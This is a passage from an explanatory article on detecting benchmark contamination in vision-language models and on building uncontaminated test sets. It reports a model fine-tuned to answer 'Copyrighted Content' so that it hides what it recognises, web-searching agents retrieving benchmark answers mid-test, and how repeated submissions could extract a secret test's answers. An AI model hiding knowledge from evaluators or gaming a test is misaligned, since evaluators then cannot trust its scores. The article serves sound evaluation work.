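(The paper's main comparison gives other figures for Qwen2-VL, which match those for models trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. The ones here come from its full results for MMStar alone.)

The clean models did better on the redrawn pictures than on the originals, and every contaminated model did worse. The drop usually grew with more training passes, though not in every series. The rule also flagged models trained on reworded questions, and it worked with pairs of real photographs. A clean LLaVA scored about 66% on both halves of the pairs, while versions trained on one half scored 16 to 46 points lower on the other. The rule still flagged the contaminated models when OpenAI's o3 filtered the RealWorldQA pictures, although 41 of the 294 pictures o3 kept were ones that people had rejected.

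### How close the decision can be

Clean models scored much higher on the redrawn MMStar pictures than on the originals, which shows that the redrawn pictures were much easier. This keeps the test from wrongly flagging clean models, but it can also hide contamination. If contamination had lowered LLaVA's score by 20 points on the redrawn pictures and raised it by 5 on the originals, LLaVA would still have scored higher on the redrawn ones and passed the test.

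On RealWorldQA, the clean Qwen2-VL correctly answered 310 original items and 315 redrawn ones. After one LoRA pass over reworded versions of the questions, it correctly answered 319 and 315, respectively. The verdict changed from clean to contaminated, but the differences of five and four answers out of 440 could both be due to chance.

The result was also close in the most realistic experiment, in which the team mixed RealWorldQA into a much larger training set. The contaminated LLaVA answered only eight fewer questions correctly with the redrawn pictures than with the originals. A commercial model's training data would dilute a benchmark far more. The rule needs a margin of error before an evaluator can use it to accuse a developer of contamination.

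Training can also cause false negatives when it improves scores on the altered pictures too. The team tested this by having models describe 500 pairs of generated pictures in their own words. After one training pass over one half of the pairs, three of the four contaminated versions of LLaVA did slightly better on the other half, so the rule didn't detect them. They scored about 88% on both halves, while the clean model scored 72% and 77%.

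Park and colleagues also applied the rule to four released models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four did better on the redrawn RealWorldQA pictures, as the team expected of clean models. But the team had assumed the models were clean, so the result cannot show how often the method labels a contaminated model clean.

The evaluator can change the digits on the passport without an image generator. If the model still answers "X0001234", that is much stronger evidence of contamination than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes.

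### Where the rival tests failed

Park and colleagues tried other detectors on the same contaminated models. The results on MMStar were poor, especially for six contaminated versions of LLaVA:

- **Easier options.** The tester replaces the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions and looks for a drop in accuracy. The clean LLaVA gained 34 points and the contaminated versions gained 1 to 21, so the rule missed all six. The gains differ enough that a comparison with the clean model would have exposed them, but outsiders have no clean model.
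- **Rotated options.** A question counts only if the model answers it correctly with the options in every rotation. The clean LLaVA lost 11.7 points under this rule. A contaminated version should lose more, but one lost only 5.1 and another gained 1.2. (The gain should be impossible if the original order was one of the rotations, so the two scores may come from different set-ups.)
- **No-image test.** Accuracy without the pictures should rise after contamination. It did in five versions. In the sixth, after three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, it fell from 19.4% to 8.7%.
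- **Probability of the original wording.** One test checks whether a model finds the original version of the benchmark text more probable than shuffled versions. It gave a *p*-value of 0.006 for the clean Qwen2-VL, which would normally count as strong evidence of contamination.

Rotated options and the no-image test detected every contaminated LLaVA on RealWorldQA, so they have some use despite their failures on MMStar. Both also needed the clean model for comparison. The paper lists Song and colleagues' tests as meeting none of the three requirements but gives no results for them.

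### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Training makes the model assign higher probabilities to the text in that data, so unusual confidence may be a sign of familiarity. One widely used measure, Min-K%, takes the tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(*x*) = average of log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

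The idea is that a model assigns higher probabilities to even the least likely words of a text it was trained on than to the least likely words of a new text. The tester usually does not know a picture's training caption, so she sends the picture with an instruction and calculates the measure from the instruction or from the model's description.

Researchers test these methods on pictures known to have been in the training data (members) and pictures known not to have been (non-members). The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member as more likely to have been in the training data than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

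*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed a flaw in VL-MIA/Flickr, a test collection on which some methods had appeared to work very well. The best one reached 95.5% for LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. The collection's 300 members came from COCO, whose makers gathered their photographs before 2014, while its 300 non-members were posted on Flickr from 2024 onwards. A small image classifier trained on half of these pictures reached 99.1% on the other half without any access to a vision-language model.

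The classifier must have learned how the two groups of photographs differ, because it could not have detected membership. For example, the COCO photographs showed more wildlife and natural scenes, and the newer ones showed more man-made objects. In a second collection, the non-members were images generated from the members' captions. The subjects matched, but fine texture alone was enough to separate the two groups, with an AUC of 99.6%.

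Zhu and colleagues tested whether membership inference also relied on such differences. They combined parts of the two collections into groups that came from different sources but contained only non-members. A method that detects only membership should not be able to tell these groups apart. However, Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K%, separated them with an AUC of 75.0% for LLaVA-1.5, and another method reached 90.5% for LLaVA-OneVision.

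Similar caution applies to the medical audit by Xu, Wu and Ryu, because even a model with no known medical training showed a difference between the flagged pictures and the rest. Answers about pictures from one source can be easier to predict than answers about pictures from another, even for a model that has trained on neither.

### What remains when the pictures match

To make the test fair, Zhu and colleagues took members and non-members from the randomly divided training and test portions of the same dataset. On COCO, the image classifier's AUC fell to 49.0%, so the groups no longer looked different. The best membership result across four open model families was 56.8%. On scanned pages from DocVQA, the best membership result was 57.9%, and the classifier reached 54.9% using only the images.

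The team also trained classifiers on the models' internal numbers, which outsiders cannot obtain for a commercial model. Most of these classifiers still had an AUC below 65%. Detection was no easier on larger models, at least within the LLaVA-OneVision family, which the team tested up to 72 billion parameters.

Repeated training and access to the exact training text both improved the results. The AUC for LLaVA-1.5 was about 65% after ten passes over DocVQA pages, and access to the exact text raised it to about 77% after only three passes. Checking the exact text is promising for benchmarks, whose questions and answers are often public, provided that the developer reveals token probabilities and the leaked copy used the same words. Developers often replace the captions of web pictures, so the tester may not know what text to check.

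The third was to average the scores of many pictures. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUC = *N*(*d*/√2)

where *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over *k* independent pictures multiplies *d* by √*k*. An AUC of 55% for single pictures therefore becomes about 90% for sets of 100. A benchmark is a set of pictures, so this would suit an evaluator who suspects that all of it leaked.

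Averaging magnifies accidental differences in the same way. With 300 pictures in each group, the AUC for single pictures can easily reach 52.4% by luck. If a tester repeatedly draws sets of 100 from those same pictures, as Zhu and colleagues did, the formula turns 52.4% into about 72%. An evaluator would therefore need a large, randomly chosen part of the benchmark that its makers had never published. She could not use averaging for a single passport.

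### Naming a film from one frame

A different approach is to ask the model what a picture is from. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with films in *DIS-CO*. They collected 140 frames from each of 100 popular films and asked models for the title without offering any options. A guess is right 25% of the time when there are four options, but only 0.01% of the time when there are 10,000 possible titles. If a film is so famous that a model is 100 times as likely to name it as an average film, a guess is still right only 1% of the time.

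Half of the films came out in 2022 or earlier and could have been in the training data. The rest came out in 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended. For each film, 100 "main" frames showed important characters and 40 "neutral" frames showed landscapes, objects or minor characters.

A model can name *Frozen* from a picture of its heroine because she appears in posters, trailers and reviews in its training data. The neutral frames reduce this problem. Duarte and colleagues also had a small vision-language model write a detailed caption for every frame, then asked the tested model to name the film from the caption alone. They excluded frames whose captions were enough to identify the film. Because some titles had been announced in advance, they also used the newer films to measure how often models name a film correctly before its release.

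GPT-4o named the right film for 33.8% of the neutral frames from older films, and for 22.6% after this removal. For the newer films, the figure was 0.2%. It named the right film from captions alone for 12.8% of the older films' neutral frames.

The team also tested ten people on 200 frames, and these people recognised 19.0% of the neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they had not. Duarte and colleagues conclude that general knowledge cannot explain GPT-4o's results. This is good evidence that GPT-4o had met pictures from these films, but it doesn't establish that the films themselves were in its training data. The people had not studied billions of web pictures, which include stills and trailers. A caption can also omit details that identify a film, such as a drawing style or an actor's face.

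The comparison with newer films has a weakness similar to that of VL-MIA/Flickr, because the two groups differ in age. Older films have had more time to accumulate stills, reviews and fan pages. Measuring the method's false-positive rate would require older films known to be absent from training, and the study has none. GPT-4o identified 41.3% of the COCO photographs in a separate check, but this can't replace the missing test, because the photographs came from VL-MIA/Flickr and a model might recognise the typical look of a COCO picture without having been trained on that one.

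The evaluator could adapt the method by covering the name and number on the sample passport and asking whose passport it is. The answer "Maria Muster" would suggest that the model learned the name in training. She could then describe the document in words and ask again. If the model gives the same name, it may have learned it from text alone. That would matter a great deal in a copyright dispute over the picture, but it matters less for her test, because an answer learned from text can also spoil the item. She should therefore record these cases as possible leaks and keep them in the count.

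Developers can also train a model not to reveal what it recognises. Duarte and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2-VL model to answer "Copyrighted Content" for frames from *Moana*, and about 500 frames were enough. The model also gave this answer for 62.5% of the neutral frames from *The Lion King*, which were not used in the fine-tuning. A tester who counted only correct titles would have found no evidence of contamination.

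### What a negative result can mean

Suppose the evaluator has tried these methods on the sample passport and found no sign of contamination. The simplest explanation is that the passport was not in the training data. How much a negative result supports this depends on how often the method detects real cases. In the matched COCO test, most membership methods caught fewer than 10% of members when the threshold let through 5% of non-members. If she started out thinking it equally likely that a picture was or was not in training, a negative result from a method that catches 10% would leave the probability that it was at

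0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 49%

She would have learned almost nothing.

The model may also have trained on the passport picture without retaining anything about it. Zhu and colleagues point out that recent models often train on each example only once, among so many others that they retain little of it. If the model retained nothing about this passport, its score is not inflated, and the evaluator can use the picture even though a search of the training data would have found it.

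The third possibility is the dangerous one, because the model may have retained the answer in a form that the method does not detect. It may know the wording of an answer but not its position among the options, or, like the document-reading models that Pinto and colleagues studied, recall the answer only when the question has its original wording. It may also remember the name of an identity document's holder but decline to give it.

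An evaluator can estimate how often a detection method misses contamination by training an open model on copies of a test item and checking whether the method detects them. The evaluator should vary the number of copies and include the case of a single copy among many thousands of other pictures, because a method that works after three passes over a small benchmark may fail in that case. The resulting detection rate applies only to the open model, since a commercial model trained differently may retain more or less of the same item.

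## Building test sets from images the model has not seen

Evaluators who cannot tell whether a model has trained on an old test can build a new one from recent pictures, edited versions of old ones, their own photographs or images drawn by a program. They can also search public training data for copies of these images. Each method can let familiar material through, so careful test builders combine several.

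### Recent pictures from the web

A picture that did not exist when a developer collected its data cannot have been in the training set. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, use this fact to renew MMBench, a popular set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their program works as follows:

1. A vision-language model examines a sample of old items for each of the benchmark's 20 tasks and lists what the pictures have in common. Many questions about spatial relations, for example, use maps.
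2. The program looks for similar pictures on selected websites, in Google's image search (limited to uploads from the past year) and among the newest public uploads to Flickr.
3. Another model judges the first ten results of each search. If it accepts fewer than seven, the program rewrites the query, for at most three rounds.
4. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write candidate questions, each with an answer and a plan for working it out, and the program keeps the best candidate.
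5. Separate tools carry out the plan, for instance by locating objects or reading text. A text-only model then works out the answer from the tools' reports, and the program keeps the item only if the two answers agree.

An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Liu and colleagues estimate that making a set of the same size by hand would take one to two months and cost at least thousands of dollars. The first version has about 5,900 items, and people who checked random samples found 96.06% of the answers correct. About 230 items therefore probably have a wrong answer, so a model that made no mistakes would score about 96%.

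The one-year limit applies to the date of the upload, so a recent upload can contain an old picture. People scan old photographs, repost pictures from other sites and illustrate new articles with stock images. One published example shows a signed painting from an article about improving one's paintings, and the painting may have been online long before the article. If a travel blog posted Norland's old specimen passport last week, the search would count it as new.

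*LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) takes its pictures from scientific papers newly posted on the preprint server arXiv. The first version used 250 papers from ten fields, which yielded 7,328 questions about figures and 9,000 about tables. GPT-4o wrote the questions. A text-only model then tried them several times without the pictures, and the program removed the questions that the model consistently got right, about 30% of the total. Claude Sonnet then checked the remaining answers against the pictures.

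In a manual trial, this last check reduced the share of wrong answers by 38.5%, so most of them remained. The remaining wrong answers seem to have had little effect on the scores. On 1,000 items that people had verified, the models' scores differed from those on the full set by an average of just over two percentage points.

A larger concern is that Claude Sonnet helped select the questions and then got the highest scores, 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables. The next best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 66.6% and 62.1%. Shabtay and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and also made a version in which Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them. The ranking stayed the same, but Claude took part in both versions, so the comparison cannot show how it would do on questions it did not help write or select.

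Papers can also contain old figures, so a paper's date is only the latest date its figures could have first appeared. Authors reprint diagrams from earlier work, and they may have shown a chart in a talk or a blog post a year before the paper came out.

An image that is new when a test is published may later enter training data. Shabtay and colleagues publish each version of LiveXiv with its answers, so any developer who collects data afterwards may include it. The first version, from 2024, tested the models of that time on unseen images, but current models may have trained on it. An item is safe only for models whose training, including fine-tuning, ended before the item became public. Fine-tuning may use data newer than the cutoff date a developer announces for pre-training.

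Frequent replacement creates a problem of its own, because scores on different versions are not comparable unless someone runs all the old models again. LiveXiv avoids most of this work with a method from educational testing. It assigns each model *i* a skill θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

*p*(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A model whose skill exceeds a question's difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. When a new version of the test appears, the team runs three to five of the old models on it, estimates the difficulty of the new questions from their answers, and predicts the scores of the other models. With 19 models, this avoids roughly 75% to 85% of the repeat runs. The predicted score would be too high for a model that had memorised the earlier version, because the memorised answers would inflate the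 estimate of its skill.

### Editing the pictures and questions of an old test

Yang and colleagues, who found close matches for many benchmark pictures in public training sets, propose editing the existing items instead of replacing them. They use three edits for pictures:

- **Adding an object.** GPT-4V suggests an object and a place for it, and an image-editing model paints it in.
- **Removing an object.** A program outlines and numbers everything in the picture. GPT-4V picks something that the question does not depend on, and the editing model paints over it.
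- **Expanding the picture.** The editing model paints new surroundings to make the picture 1.5 times as large.

The question edits replace words with synonyms, rephrase the sentence as a different kind of user might, or add a helpful or irrelevant description of the picture. Another vision-language model, InternVL-2, then checks whether the original answer is still right. If an edited item fails five times, the original stays in the test. The table shows how each edit affected GPT-4o's accuracy on a tenth of SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark.

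| Edit | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Object added | 70.9% |
| Object removed | 78.1% |
| Picture expanded | 73.7% |
| Synonyms | 77.0% |
| Question rephrased | 75.9% |
| Helpful description added | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant description added | 74.7% |

Yang and colleagues repeated their search for overlap on the hardest combination of edits and found far fewer matches with the training sets. They also argue that developers cannot easily train on every variant because the editing is partly random.

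The model may still recognise the items even when the search finds fewer matches. A large new object can push a picture below the search's similarity threshold while leaving the rest of it unchanged. If the evaluator adds a coffee cup beside the sample passport and widens the desk it lies on, the page still shows the name Maria Muster and the number X0001234, and a model that has memorised the specimen can still recite both.

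Yang and colleagues also designed every edit to keep the original answer correct, so a remembered answer is still marked correct. For memorisation to lower a model's score, an edit has to change the answer, as Park and colleagues did by redrawing road signs. Yang and colleagues' most useful edit against memorisation may be rewording the question, since this sharply reduced recall in experiments by Pinto and colleagues.

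The check on the answers has two further weaknesses. Yang and colleagues do not say how many items failed it five times, so an unknown number of originals remain in the edited tests. InternVL-2, which they used for the check, was also one of the models they tested.

### Confidence on recent and edited pictures

Liu and colleagues tried to measure whether recent pictures reduce memorisation more than edited ones do. They used PaCoST, a method that compares a model's confidence on a question with its confidence on a paraphrase. For each item *i*, they calculated

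Δᵢ = confidence on the original wording − confidence on the paraphrase

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. A model that has memorised a question should be surer of itself when it receives the original wording. The team tested Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters on MMBench, on MMBench-Live, and on pictures edited in the three ways that Yang and colleagues proposed. The effect size is the mean shift divided by its standard deviation.

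| Test | Mean shift | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| MMBench-Live | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Object added | 0.042 | 0.22 |
| Object removed | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| Picture expanded | 0.042 | 0.21 |

Recent pictures look best on this measure and edited ones worst, but Liu and colleagues caution that the measure is indirect. It responds mainly to memorised text and cannot distinguish a leaked picture from other kinds of exposure, so they use it only for comparisons, not to decide whether a benchmark is contaminated.

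GPT-5 Mini, which helped write the questions for MMBench-Live, came out after Qwen2.5-VL, so Qwen2.5-VL cannot have trained on them. The shift on MMBench-Live is still statistically significant (*p* is about 3 in a million), so something other than memorised questions must cause at least part of it, such as paraphrases that read less naturally than the originals.

Memorisation also does not easily explain the high values for the edited pictures. Adding an object does not make a question more familiar, yet the shift is more than three times as large as on the original MMBench. Its standard deviation is about twice that on MMBench-Live, which suggests that the model's confidence was less stable on edited pictures. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer recent pictures. The better reason to prefer them is that a new picture with a new question has a new answer, whereas the edited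 pictures keep the old answers.

### Private photographs and secret answers

An evaluator who takes her own photographs and does not publish them need not rely on upload dates. This mainly requires people's time. For part of a test of diagnosing disease from microscope images, *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used material from an internal library for trainee pathologists. Four pathologists had independently photographed areas of each slide and then agreed on the most representative pictures.

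The library still needed cleaning. Its 3,291 files included only 2,586 distinct ones, because staff had filed the same case under several organs and names. If the duplicates had stayed, one case could have entered the test several times under different diagnoses. A pathologist also checked the order of the pictures in all 436 finished cases and corrected it in 76.

Zhang and colleagues, whose audit found the same patients in the training and test sets of pathology models, make three recommendations for future benchmarks:

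- **Independent and partly private test sets.** Benchmark makers should collect cases from hospitals that do not contribute to the major training sets and never release part of the test. Developers should upload their models to an isolated server instead of downloading the test, and the server should limit how often they can submit.
- **Disclosure.** Developers who claim results on new material should list all their training collections, including those behind the image encoder. They should also report the overlap with the test and give separate scores for familiar and new cases.
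- **Shared auditing tools.** Researchers should maintain a public program that compares new training collections with existing tests. It should match patient and slide numbers where these exist, and image fingerprints where someone has removed the labels.

The recommendations support one another. Keeping a test private protects only against future leaks, while disclosure and auditing can reveal that its pictures were already in circulation. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers or unreadable pictures. A small public sample, made the same way as the private part, lets them at least judge the test's quality.

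An evaluator can test an open model on an isolated server by copying the model's weights onto it. The developer of a commercial model is unlikely to share the weights, so the evaluator has to send the test to the developer's servers. The company then has every picture and question, even if it never receives the answer key. Whether it may store them or train on them depends on its terms, which can differ between a business account and a free app. If it does train on them, its staff or a stronger model could supply the missing answers. Even a test that has never been public may therefore be in the training data of later models from a company whose earlier models took it.

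Repeated testing can leak information about a test even if the images remain secret. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that all read 80% of receipts correctly, and submits each one to a secret test of 500 receipts. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points. If the errors are independent across versions, the best of the 20 scores will be about 3.3 points too high on average. In practice, the excess will be smaller, because similar models tend to fail on the same receipts. But a developer who keeps the best version, modifies it and submits it again is gradually fitting the model to this test.

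Detailed scores make it easier to work out a test's hidden answers. On a test of 500 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.2 points. If the server reports tenths of a point, a developer who controls the submitted answers can change one and learn from the score whether it was right. Limits on submissions slow this down, and rounding the score to whole points hides most single changes.

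### Generated and rendered pictures

When a program renders a receipt from a list of items and prices, the evaluator already has the correct answers and doesn't need to label the image by hand. The evaluator can also change one thing at a time, for instance by rendering the same receipt with three different totals or at four levels of blur. DocXPand-25k used this kind of control to fill in identity cards for fictional states.

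Rendered documents tend to be too clean. Real receipts have faded ink, folds and shadows, and a model that reads perfect print may fail on them. Printing the receipts and photographing the paper makes them more realistic but takes some manual work. The method also depends on keeping the program private, because a developer who can run it can train a model on a million receipts with the same fonts, layouts and shop names. The model would then have been trained on the same kind of picture as the test uses, even if no test picture was in the training data.

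Image generators produce more natural scenes from a written description but follow it less reliably, which is why Park and colleagues had to discard so many redrawn pictures. Liu and colleagues warn that when the requirements are complex, generated tests can drift from the kind of pictures in the original test. Zhu and colleagues found that generated pictures also differ from photographs in texture, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar texture rather than difficulty with the content.

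An image generator learns from existing pictures. If the evaluator asks it for "a sample passport", it may return something close to a specimen it was trained on. And if a developer has used the same generator to produce training data, the developer's model will already have been trained on images in that style. The evaluator can depend less on any one generator by using several, but she should still search the results for near-copies of existing pictures.

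### A documented search for copies

The *CaseScope* team searched for copies of its pictures and published the details. The collection it searched contained 228,899 public pathology images, nearly all of them panels from figures in medical papers. For each of its own 5,254 images, the program did the following:

1. It retrieved the five closest public images according to a pathology version of CLIP, provided their cosine similarity was at least 0.93.
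2. It compared each pair by perceptual hash and by pixel correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones.
3. It accepted a pair as copies if their hashes differed by at most 8 bits and either the cosine similarity was at least 0.95 or the correlation at least 0.5. It also accepted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99 and a correlation of at least 0.4.

The program found no copies. The team then looked at 120 of its images that looser rules had flagged, and in every case the matching image showed different tissue.

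The team needed the correlation check because different pictures of the same diseased tissue can be very similar. When it cleaned its own library, it examined 22 pairs that only the embeddings had matched, with similarities above 0.985. In 20 of them, the two pictures showed different areas of tissue.

*CaseScope* notes that its program compares whole images and would miss a test picture that appears only as part of a larger published figure. This matters most for the other part of the test, 800 cases with figures from published atlases. A training collection made from scanned books or PDF files might contain whole pages with several of these figures on each. The collection searched is also tiny compared with the billions of pictures used to train a commercial model. The pictures in the teaching cases came from an internal library, which is better evidence than the search that a model has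 not seen them.

A report of "no copies found" is hard to interpret unless readers know how many copies the search would have caught. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) describes a comparison of all 4.69 million pairs among 3,064 brain scans. It reports no exact copies, but notes that nobody had measured how many altered copies the first stage would retrieve. An evaluator can measure this by planting altered copies. She could crop, rotate or recompress 200 pictures from the public collection, search for them, and report the share found for each kind of alteration.

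If a search for duplicates is too loose, it also flags images that only look alike. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that a common setting for perceptual hashes flagged 93% of the test pictures in a set of chest X-rays. For brain scans, the study used pixel correlation instead and counted the matches at several thresholds. In one collection, 460 test pictures had a match at 0.98 and 432 still had one at 0.995. Such a stable count suggests real copies, because lookalikes would drop out as the threshold rises.

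Xu, Wu and Ryu noticed another sign of false alarms in their medical audit. A single published figure was the closest match for several different test pictures. Receipts from one supermarket chain would probably produce the same pattern.

### Models that search the web during the test

A model can also find the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) use the title term for cases in which a model's web search returns the test question, or a near-copy of it, along with the answer. They tested web-searching AI agents on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

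Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three kinds of exposure. A search may turn up web addresses that point to a benchmark, a page with the question or its source but no answer, or a page with both question and answer. They tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. For MedMCQA, an older set that many exam websites have copied, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

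It was right on about 95% of those questions and about 85% of the other MedMCQA questions. If the two groups were equally difficult, the published score of 87.3% was about 2.4 points too high. The highest inflation the paper reports is 4%, on part of Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the full score and the score on questions whose searches returned no suspicious addresses. But the agent found answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to the score.

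Finding the answers to many test questions online doesn't necessarily raise a model's score much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could answer almost all the questions without those pages.

Blocking a few websites does not reliably prevent leakage. Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated medical sources, found none of the 100 MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on another benchmark, whose makers had written the questions from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents, that developers publish the full record of searches, and that benchmark makers restrict access to their data.

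Both studies are mainly about text questions. With pictures, an agent with an image search tool could look up the sample passport by its appearance and read the document number in a caption, even if the picture is newer than the model's training data. A test of reading therefore needs web access switched off, or at least a log of every search.

### A procedure for shop receipts

Suppose the evaluator now wants to know how well models read receipts from shops in her country, and aims for about 500 usable pictures.

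1. **Source.** Collect 650 paper receipts for purchases made after the newest model's training ended. Use at least 200 shops, with no more than four receipts from any one, because receipts from one chain share a layout. A receipt prints its own date, so a photograph of it cannot be older than that. Photograph the receipts with several phones, some of them flat and some crumpled, after covering names and card numbers. Two people type the correct answers from the paper. Include receipts with discounts or cash rounding, so that a model cannot always work out the total by adding up the prices.

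2. **Search.** Compare the photographs with public receipt collections and open training sets on the evaluator's own computer. An online image search would send copies of the test to another company. Have people inspect the five closest matches for each picture. Search the text of those collections too, since shop, date, time and total together identify almost every receipt. Plant altered copies to measure how many the search misses, and publish the list of collections searched.

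3. **No-image test.** Put each question to an open text-only model three times, without the picture. Rewrite or remove a question if the model is right every time, as it may be when asked for the currency. Do not remove questions after one lucky answer, which is how B-Clean loses many sound items. Prefer questions that require a written answer, such as the price of the second item, to multiple choice.

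4. **Human check.** Ask two people who have not seen the paper receipts to answer from the photographs alone. If they disagree with the recorded answer, go back to the paper. Remove pictures that neither person can read, and publish the accuracy of both. If 4% of the answers were wrong, as in MMBench-Live, 20 of the 500 items would penalise a model for being right.

5. **Secrecy.** Publish 50 extra receipts as examples and keep the rest private, with the answers on a computer that has no internet connection. Run open models on an isolated machine. For commercial models, use an account whose terms forbid the company to keep the pictures or train on them, and switch off web search. Allow each developer three scored attempts a year, and report only the overall score, rounded to a whole point.

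6. **Expiry date.** Record the day on which the first private picture went to each company. Treat the set as possibly familiar to any model from that company whose training continued after that day, whatever its terms promise. Retire the whole set after a year, or earlier if a picture appears online. Before retiring it, run three to five models on both the old and the new receipts so that readers can compare scores across the two sets. Choose models that finished training before the old receipts left the building. Then publish the old set with its answers, so that others can check them.

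## What a lower score on new images shows

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 400 receipts from an old public collection and on 400 new ones. The model reads 95% of the old receipts correctly but 80% of the new ones. Contamination would explain the lower score, but so would fainter print, a different mix of shops or more mistakes in the new answer key. Researchers met this problem before vision-language models were common, when a team rebuilt a famous test and every classifier it tested did worse on the new version.

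### The remade ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers against the same ImageNet pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the high scores had come to depend on those particular pictures. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking 10,000 new pictures uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and paying online workers to check the labels. They also made a new test of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

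Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The team divided the fall into three parts, which in terms of accuracy are

old score − new score = (old score − *A*) + (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − new score)

where *A* is the model's accuracy on all pictures of the old kind, and *B* its accuracy on all pictures of the new kind. The first part measures overfitting to the old test, and contamination would appear there too. The second measures the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of picture. The third is luck in drawing the new sample, which is worth at most about one point with 10,000 pictures.

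Recht and colleagues compared models from different years to see whether scores fell because of overfitting or because the new images were harder. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old ImageNet test, so if their progress had been specific to that test, they should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The ranking also changed little. The best model on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best came first.

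Copies in the training data explained little of the drop in scores. The team found that about 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test images had near-duplicates in the training set, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of those right. For a model with an old score of 93%, accuracy on the other images would be (0.93 − 0.08 × 1.00) / 0.92, or 92.4%. The near-duplicates added 0.6 points to the old score, while models at that level lost eight or nine points on the new images.

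Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but acknowledged that they could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

### How the choice of pictures changed the score

The workers saw grids of 48 pictures and clicked those that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who clicked a picture indicates how clearly it fits the category. Recht and colleagues used this share to select three test sets from the same pool of new pictures.

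| Selection from the pool | Average share of workers who chose the picture | Change in models' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old ImageNet pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures alone moved the average score by 14 points. The matched set, which produced the well-known fall, should have been about as easy as the old pictures, for which an average of 71% of workers said the picture matched its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that it was harder because the matching let in too many unclear pictures. Only about ten workers rated each picture, so some unclear ones got a high share by luck, and the pool contained more unclear pictures than the old test did.

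The same thing can happen with receipts. Suppose 90% of people can read each receipt in the old collection. In the new pool, half the receipts are equally clear, and only 50% of people can read each of the others. The evaluator shows each new receipt to three people and keeps those that all three can read. A clear receipt has a 73% chance of passing (0.9³), and an unclear one has a 12.5% chance (0.5³), so about 15% of the receipts she keeps are unclear. New readers would be able to read 84% of her new set on average, compared with 90% of the old one, even though the first three readers could read every receipt in the new set.

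Engstrom and colleagues showed each ImageNet picture, old and new, to 40 new workers. On average, 85.2% of workers said an old picture matched its label, compared with 80.7% for the supposedly matched new ones. After correcting for this difference, the researchers could not explain 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point fall in accuracy. An evaluator who matches old and new pictures should therefore measure their difficulty again with different people after selecting them.

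A check for visible differences would not have revealed the problem. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 pictures from new ones, and the best network was right only 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues used a similar check to expose unfair tests of membership inference. Two sets can pass such a check and still differ in difficulty.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

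Labels can also cause part of a drop in score. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, but ImageNet accepts only one answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) retested 315 models on the old and remade pictures. With one accepted answer, the models' scores fell by roughly 6 to 14 points. When the team accepted any valid label, scores fell by 0 to 11 points, with 78 models falling by less than one point.

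Anzaku and colleagues attribute much of the original fall to the larger share of new pictures with several valid labels, about 48% compared with 16% of the old ones. But the two sets of extra labels came from different relabelling projects. An earlier team that labelled 1,000 pictures from each set by hand found a much smaller difference, 34.4% compared with 30.0%. If the project for the new pictures accepted labels more readily, it would have made those pictures easier to get right and narrowed the gap artificially.

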